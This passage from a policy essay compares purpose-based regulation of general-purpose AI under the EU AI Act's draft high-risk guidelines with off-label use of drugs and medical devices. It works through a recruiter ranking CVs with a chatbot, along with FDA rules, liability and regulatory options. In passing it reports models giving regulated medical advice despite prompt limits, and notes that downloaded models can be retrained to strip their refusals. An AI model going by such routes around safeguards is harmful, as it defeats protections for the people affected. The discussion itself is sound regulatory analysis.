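### The Commission's draft rule for general-purpose systems

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addresses a related question: when a general-purpose system is high-risk from the start. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything, and either never rules out high-risk uses or rules them out in some documents but not in others, the draft treats the provider as intending those uses too, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

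The relevant materials include the provider's terms of service, usage policy, contracts, instructions and advertising. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

This considerably extends the definition in Article 3, which depends on the use that the provider has specified. Under paragraph 12, a provider can be taken to intend a use that it never mentioned. The Commission has some basis for this in Recital 85 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, which says that general-purpose systems "may be used as high-risk AI systems by themselves." But a provider could reasonably object that the Act distinguishes foreseeable misuse from intended purpose, and that the draft uses foreseeability to blur this distinction.

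Even the final guidelines would not settle that objection, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of the year as the adoption date, and no final version had appeared by early December.

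### A recruiter asks a chatbot to rank applicants

Suppose in 2028 a recruiter at a company in the EU pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank the applicants. The company is the deployer. It has not built anything, and it also uses the chatbot for emails and translations.

The use is plainly on the Annex III list. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system. The exceptions for limited tasks are unlikely to apply, because ranking people on their work history is probably profiling, and the Commission says the exceptions don't cover an example system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. It is still uncertain who has to carry out the provider's duties, and that depends on documents the recruiter may never have read.

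If the provider does not mention hiring in its documents but advertises the chatbot as an assistant for all kinds of work, paragraph 12 makes the chatbot a high-risk system. The provider then has to carry out the conformity assessment and meet the other requirements. The employer has only a deployer's duties, such as following the instructions, arranging human oversight and telling applicants about the system.

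This would surprise many companies. Before the draft appeared, Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* concluded that general workplace tools do not "generally" become high-risk when people use them in decisions about hiring and performance. If the provider took that view and never treated its chatbot as high-risk, it might also argue that the chatbot "has not been classified as high-risk" and that Article 25 therefore makes the employer the provider. The draft suggests otherwise, because the Act determines the classification and a provider should not benefit from getting it wrong. No court has ruled on this.

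**If the documents consistently exclude hiring**, the chatbot is not high-risk on that account, and the recruiter is using it outside its intended purpose. On the usual reading of Article 25, the employer has changed that purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a nearly identical case, in which Microsoft's policy forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications but someone at a customer company does so anyway. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realizing it.

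The employer would then have to produce technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a system whose workings it cannot see. If the exclusion is clear enough, the chatbot's provider does not have to help. In practice, the employer could only stop using the chatbot for hiring or buy a proper hiring tool, which may be what lawmakers wanted. But it can do either only if it knows what its recruiter is doing, and it is unclear how the Act would treat a single employee who broke company rules.

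**The provider forbids hiring uses in its terms but promotes them in its marketing.** Its website shows a manager sorting CVs with the chatbot. Under the draft, the exclusion fails and the chatbot is high-risk, so the provider has the same duties as in the first case. American regulators treat sham disclaimers on drugs in much the same way. The employer is again a deployer, even though it has broken the terms of service.

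The recruiter does the same thing in all three cases, and the applicants face the same risk of an unfair ranking. Paragraph 12 gives a provider good reason to exclude every high-risk use in writing and keep its marketing consistent with that exclusion. It does not require the provider to make the chatbot refuse those uses. If recruiters ignored the exclusion, the duties would fall on thousands of employers who are much less able to test the chatbot than its provider is.

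### Whether a written limit is enough

Lawmakers chose a different approach for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on selling applies if the system is intended to generate this material. It also applies if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it.

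A company that sells a general image generator therefore cannot rely on its terms of service alone. The official explanation lists usage restrictions as one possible safeguard, along with training the model to refuse and filtering its output. But the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. If the Act applied the same test to hiring, the chatbot's provider would have to show that it had taken effective steps to stop recruiters from using the chatbot to rank applicants.

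American law on medical devices raises the same difficulty, and there is some experimental evidence on it. Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. One condition is that the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. Under FDA guidance, software that supports time-critical decisions does not qualify, because a doctor in an emergency has no time for such a review. General-purpose chatbots reached the public without FDA authorization for any medical use.

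Gary Weissman and colleagues (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two general models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, would avoid giving advice that the FDA regulates as a medical device function. They gave the models clinical scenarios about preventive care and emergencies, with prompts that included the FDA's criteria. The models' answers stayed within the criteria in the preventive care scenarios, but both models gave device-like advice in the emergencies.

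The study measured what the models wrote, not how doctors used it. Both models are also several generations old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But the researchers put the limits in the prompt, where they could affect the answer directly. A clause in the terms of service does not affect the output unless the provider trains the model to respect it or blocks the use in some other way.

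## Does the comparison with off-label drugs hold for general-purpose models?

The argument from off-label drugs to general-purpose AI runs as follows:

1. When regulators tie their review to a purpose, they examine only the uses that the maker states.
2. Drugs have narrow indications, and doctors still prescribe them widely for other things.
3. A general-purpose model has no main use at all.
4. A review tied to purpose will therefore leave most of what people do with such a model unexamined.

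The argument would be valid without the comparison to drugs such as gabapentin. If reviewers look only at stated uses and a model has no particular stated use, they will miss most of its use. The prescribing figures add some evidence that even licensed professionals use a product for more than its approval covers when it can do more.

The conclusion is also less alarming than it sounds, because most uses of a chatbot need no review. The EU AI Act reserves its strict rules for high-risk uses, so the concern is how much high-risk use escapes them. Nobody seems to have estimated this in a way comparable to the 21% figure for off-label prescriptions in America.

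Writers who describe AI use as "off-label" are mostly writing about medical AI, where the term fits almost literally. Those who write about general-purpose models tend to draw comparisons with FDA approval as a whole and say less about how doctors prescribe drugs once they are approved. Readers often have to work out for themselves how off-label prescribing compares with the use of chatbots.

### Off-label use of medical AI

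The FDA treats much medical AI as a device and clears it for a particular use. According to *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026), 1,195 of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorized went through the 510(k) pathway. This requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial.

Kim's main example is Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and alerts a doctor to review the suspicious ones first. The FDA cleared it for sorting scans, not for diagnosis, but to sort them the model has to do something close to diagnosing them. If doctors notice that the alerts are usually right, they may start to rely on them for diagnosis, and this could become standard practice before anyone has tested it. A missed stroke would then matter more, because doctors still read unflagged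 scans when the tool is used only for sorting, but may not look closely if they take the lack of an alert to mean there is no stroke.

Kim calls this use "conceivable" but does not report any doctor doing it. He does cite some evidence for the underlying worry, from research in which AI advice improved clinicians' decisions when it was right but harmed them much more when it was wrong.

*Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence Models in Healthcare* (Krishnamoorthy, Sjoding and Wiens, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of support for an off-label use of AI. As Kim describes them, empirical support comes from testing the model in the new setting on enough cases to measure how well it works. Mechanistic support comes from reasoning about how the new use differs from the approved one, which requires understanding how the model reaches its decisions.

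Kim contrasts a type of catheter, which the FDA approved for the deep veins of the arm, with Adderall, a drug for attention deficit disorder. Doctors who want to put the catheter elsewhere can compare its width and flow rate with what the new site needs. They can't make a similar comparison for Adderall. Testing showed loss of appetite as a side effect, and one doctor later prescribed the drug to about 800 children for weight loss, but he could not have worked out a safe dose for that from its chemistry. Kim thinks AI models resemble the drug because their inner workings are too complex to reason from, and that regulators should therefore insist on tests.

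This seems right about AI, but Kim is too generous about how doctors prescribe drugs off-label. He suggests that off-label use has done less harm than one might expect because doctors have relied on the right kind of evidence for each product. The American and Quebec prescribing studies give little support to that view, since most of the off-label prescriptions they covered lacked good evidence.

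Kim proposes letting the FDA refuse to clear an AI device because of uses its maker has not proposed. That could work for a stroke tool, which has one or two obvious further uses. Applied to a general-purpose model, it would give the FDA grounds to refuse almost anything.

Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, doubts that clinicians know enough about AI to make an informed choice to use it off-label. Respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, split over whether health professionals should use an AI tool only for the purpose its makers designed it for. One pointed out that doctors already prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others wanted people to keep to the designed use because it is the most likely to have had a safety evaluation.

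Language models make it harder to tell when a use is off-label. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer starts from a device's intended use, identifies and reduces the risks of that use, and monitors the device after sale. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, argue that this sequence breaks down for a language model, even one that its maker has adapted to medicine. They imagine a model that helps family doctors look for lung cancer on X-rays of patients aged 40 to 85. One doctor asks it to check for cancer, but another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, which requires telling several lung diseases apart, a task its maker did not plan for. They want manufacturers to work backward from the users, hazards and tasks that might arise to an intended use they can defend.

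A published commentary on the paper replies that regulators already have experience with this problem, because doctors have long used drugs and devices in ways the makers did not intend. It also warns that trying to foresee every use of a language model could make the rules unworkable, and suggests that hospitals and other health systems may have to do more of the checking.

The mismatch between tested and actual uses is old. But a doctor who prescribes gabapentin for migraine knows that migraine is not epilepsy, while a doctor who rewords a question to a language model may not notice that the new question falls outside what anyone has tested.

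### A label and a prescriber

A use can be off-label only if there is a label. Cleared medical AI has one, and *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, advises users to read it so that they know what the FDA cleared the tool to do. For health AI more widely, researchers have proposed a label modeled on the one for prescription drugs. It would list approved uses, "ingredients" and possible side effects, according to an interview in MIT News' *Should we label AI systems like prescription drugs?*

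A general chatbot has no equivalent to the list of approved uses on a drug's label. Its usage policy mainly lists what customers must not do, and a use that isn't on that list may still be untested. A list of approved uses would be hard to write. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare general-purpose models to a Swiss army knife and consider it impossible to specify every use in advance. They cite a study that found at least a hundred categories of use for large language models. Without a list of approved uses, nobody can calculate what share of a chatbot's use is off-label.

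A drug also reaches patients only through a licensed prescriber. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether approval regulation could work for the most advanced AI models. Under approval regulation, a regulator requires tests and may refuse market entry based on the results. They point out that drug approval developed alongside other institutions. Professional prescribers control how a drug is used after approval, and the threat of lawsuits does too, though less visibly. They judged that similar institutions for AI were still at an early stage in 2024.

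*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the policy research group AI Now Institute, describes doctors and insurers as a second safeguard when FDA review has not been rigorous enough, because they can refuse to recommend a drug or pay for it. It finds no similar professional obligations in AI, and stresses that the person who uses an AI system is often not the person it affects. A doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest, whereas a recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank applicants works for the employer, and the applicants may never learn that a chatbot was used.

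The prescriber's role is easy to overstate, though. Doctors wrote those poorly supported prescriptions, and some may not have known that the use was off-label. Some chatbot users are also professionals. Coglianese and Crum note that an accomplished lawyer should be able to tell when a model has invented a court case, although a prisoner without a lawyer probably will not.

In one respect, the provider of an online chatbot has more control than a drug company. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so it can study what people use the chatbot for and block some of those uses. A drug company usually cannot see what each prescription is for, and it cannot make a pill work only for the diseases it was approved to treat.

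### Whether test results carry over

Trials of an epilepsy drug show what doses people tolerate and some of its effects on the rest of the body. A doctor can use this information whatever the diagnosis, even though the trials cannot show whether the drug helps with another condition, such as migraine. Kim argues that dose limits from clinical trials partly reduce the danger of off-label use. Carpenter and Ezell add that researchers have studied common harms such as liver damage for decades, so regulators know where to look for most of the risk.

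Even for drugs, approval for one use gives only limited information about safety in another. The FDA had approved Depo-Medrol for injection into joints, but that did not make it safe inside the eye.

Evidence from one use carries over to other uses less with AI than with drugs. A chatbot that ranks job applicants fairly may still give dangerous advice about chest pain. Even for the same task, results do not always hold in a new setting. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for reading medical images, 70 of which were less accurate on data from outside their developers' datasets. About half lost 5% or less, but a few lost more than 20%. Those systems were narrow, and current general-purpose models may cope better with a change of setting because they learn from far more varied data.

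Some findings about a general-purpose model should still apply widely. For example, a model that often invents facts will be a worse assistant in almost any job. But models have no equivalent of a drug's maximum dose, a single number that limits the harm even in uses nobody has studied.

A drug's molecule also stays the same after sale, while companies can retrain a general-purpose model on their own data or connect it to software that lets it act. Carpenter and Ezell say these changes can alter a model's risks and make it unclear when a regulator is dealing with a new product. In an experiment Kim describes, researchers repeatedly retrained BERT, an early language model, and varied only the random starting values of its final layer. The resulting models differed in accuracy by tens of percentage points. Current models are far larger than BERT, so the effect may be smaller in them, but a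 regulator would have to test a modified model to find out.

These changes also make evidence harder to pool. Reports from thousands of gabapentin patients all concern the same molecule, while reports about a chatbot may concern several versions of a model with different instructions and tools. However, a provider that finds a fault in an online chatbot can correct it for everyone at once.

### Silence, changed purposes and liability

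The two legal systems treat a maker's silence about a use in almost opposite ways. A drug company can generally avoid new duties by not mentioning a use, even if it knows that doctors prescribe the drug for it. Under the EU's draft guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot would have to explicitly exclude use in hiring to avoid the duties attached to that use.

The user's position also differs. An employer that uses a general chatbot for hiring against its provider's terms may take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act, whereas a doctor who prescribes off-label is not treated as the manufacturer or expected to run the trials that the manufacturer did not.

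Separate rules cover compensation for injured people. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it, so a provider cannot escape liability simply by leaving a use out of its documents.

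American drug makers often have more protection, because courts have limited the duty to warn through the learned-intermediary rule and in other ways. The directive still gives manufacturers a defense if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though EU countries may restrict it. This defense is close to the Kentucky court's reasoning in *Stiens*.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale from a software update under its control, and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient harmed by following a chatbot's advice might therefore have a claim, but a job applicant whom the chatbot ranked unfairly would have to rely on other laws, because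 the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

### What regulators could do instead

Even people who agree that purpose-based review misses too much disagree about what to add. The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review fits best at the level of the application, where reviewers can check whether a product is safe and does its job. For the underlying model, it doubts that anyone could identify all the possible harms in advance, and it suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their models well enough for others to evaluate the applications. The experts it consulted did not agree on everything, as it noted in an earlier memo, AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*

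Reviewing AI applications would work well for a company that sells a hiring tool, but it would not cover a recruiter who pastes CVs into a general chatbot instead. The recruiter's case is the one most like off-label prescribing.

*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the British Ada Lovelace Institute that draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends that regulators also approve the model itself. It acknowledges that the FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts, but still favors approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, because the model's risks can spread to every product that other companies build on it. Critical or high-risk applications might need a second approval. Outside auditors would examine the model before sale, and companies along the supply chain would have to report incidents and restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful.

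It is hard to decide what a model would have to do to be approved. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because regulators can define the harms and measure them in large samples, while the catastrophic risks of AI have no well-established indicators. They do not think this rules out approval forever. Under the 1906 drug law, the federal government could not block a new drug before sale, and the FDA's current testing methods and legal powers took decades to develop. Lighter rules for AI, such as reporting requirements, might help regulators learn what to test.

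The US government has started looking at AI models before they are released. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to the most capable models up to 30 days beforehand. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. This kind of review doesn't need a stated purpose, since officials can test for dangerous abilities whatever the developer says the model is for. It is much less suited to finding out how well the model would do each job people later give it.

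Coglianese and Crum would rely more on the companies. They favor management-based regulation, which requires developers and users to look for risks and manage them continuously. In one of their examples, a performance standard for a model that takes restaurant orders is no longer adequate once the restaurant lets the model answer questions about life-threatening allergies. They expect companies with the right incentives to understand such uses better than a regulator can.

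Parke-Davis knew a lot about the off-label use of gabapentin and used that knowledge to sell more of the drug. A regulator that relied on AI companies to manage their own risks would need enough staff and access to notice when they were using what they knew about their models' uses to increase sales instead.

The option closest to American drug law is to keep the purpose-based rules and add controls on promotion and use. The EU's draft guidelines already move toward controls on promotion. To control use, regulators could require a provider that excluded hiring to take reasonable steps to enforce the exclusion, such as training the model to refuse to rank applicants and checking whether people get around the refusal. Weissman and colleagues' experiment with medical advice suggests that written instructions to the model might not be enough.

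Controls on use would also require the provider to monitor what customers type, which raises privacy problems that rarely arise when regulators oversee drug manufacturers. Such controls would have little effect on models that developers release for download, because anyone with suitable computers can run such a model privately and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer may never learn what they use it for.
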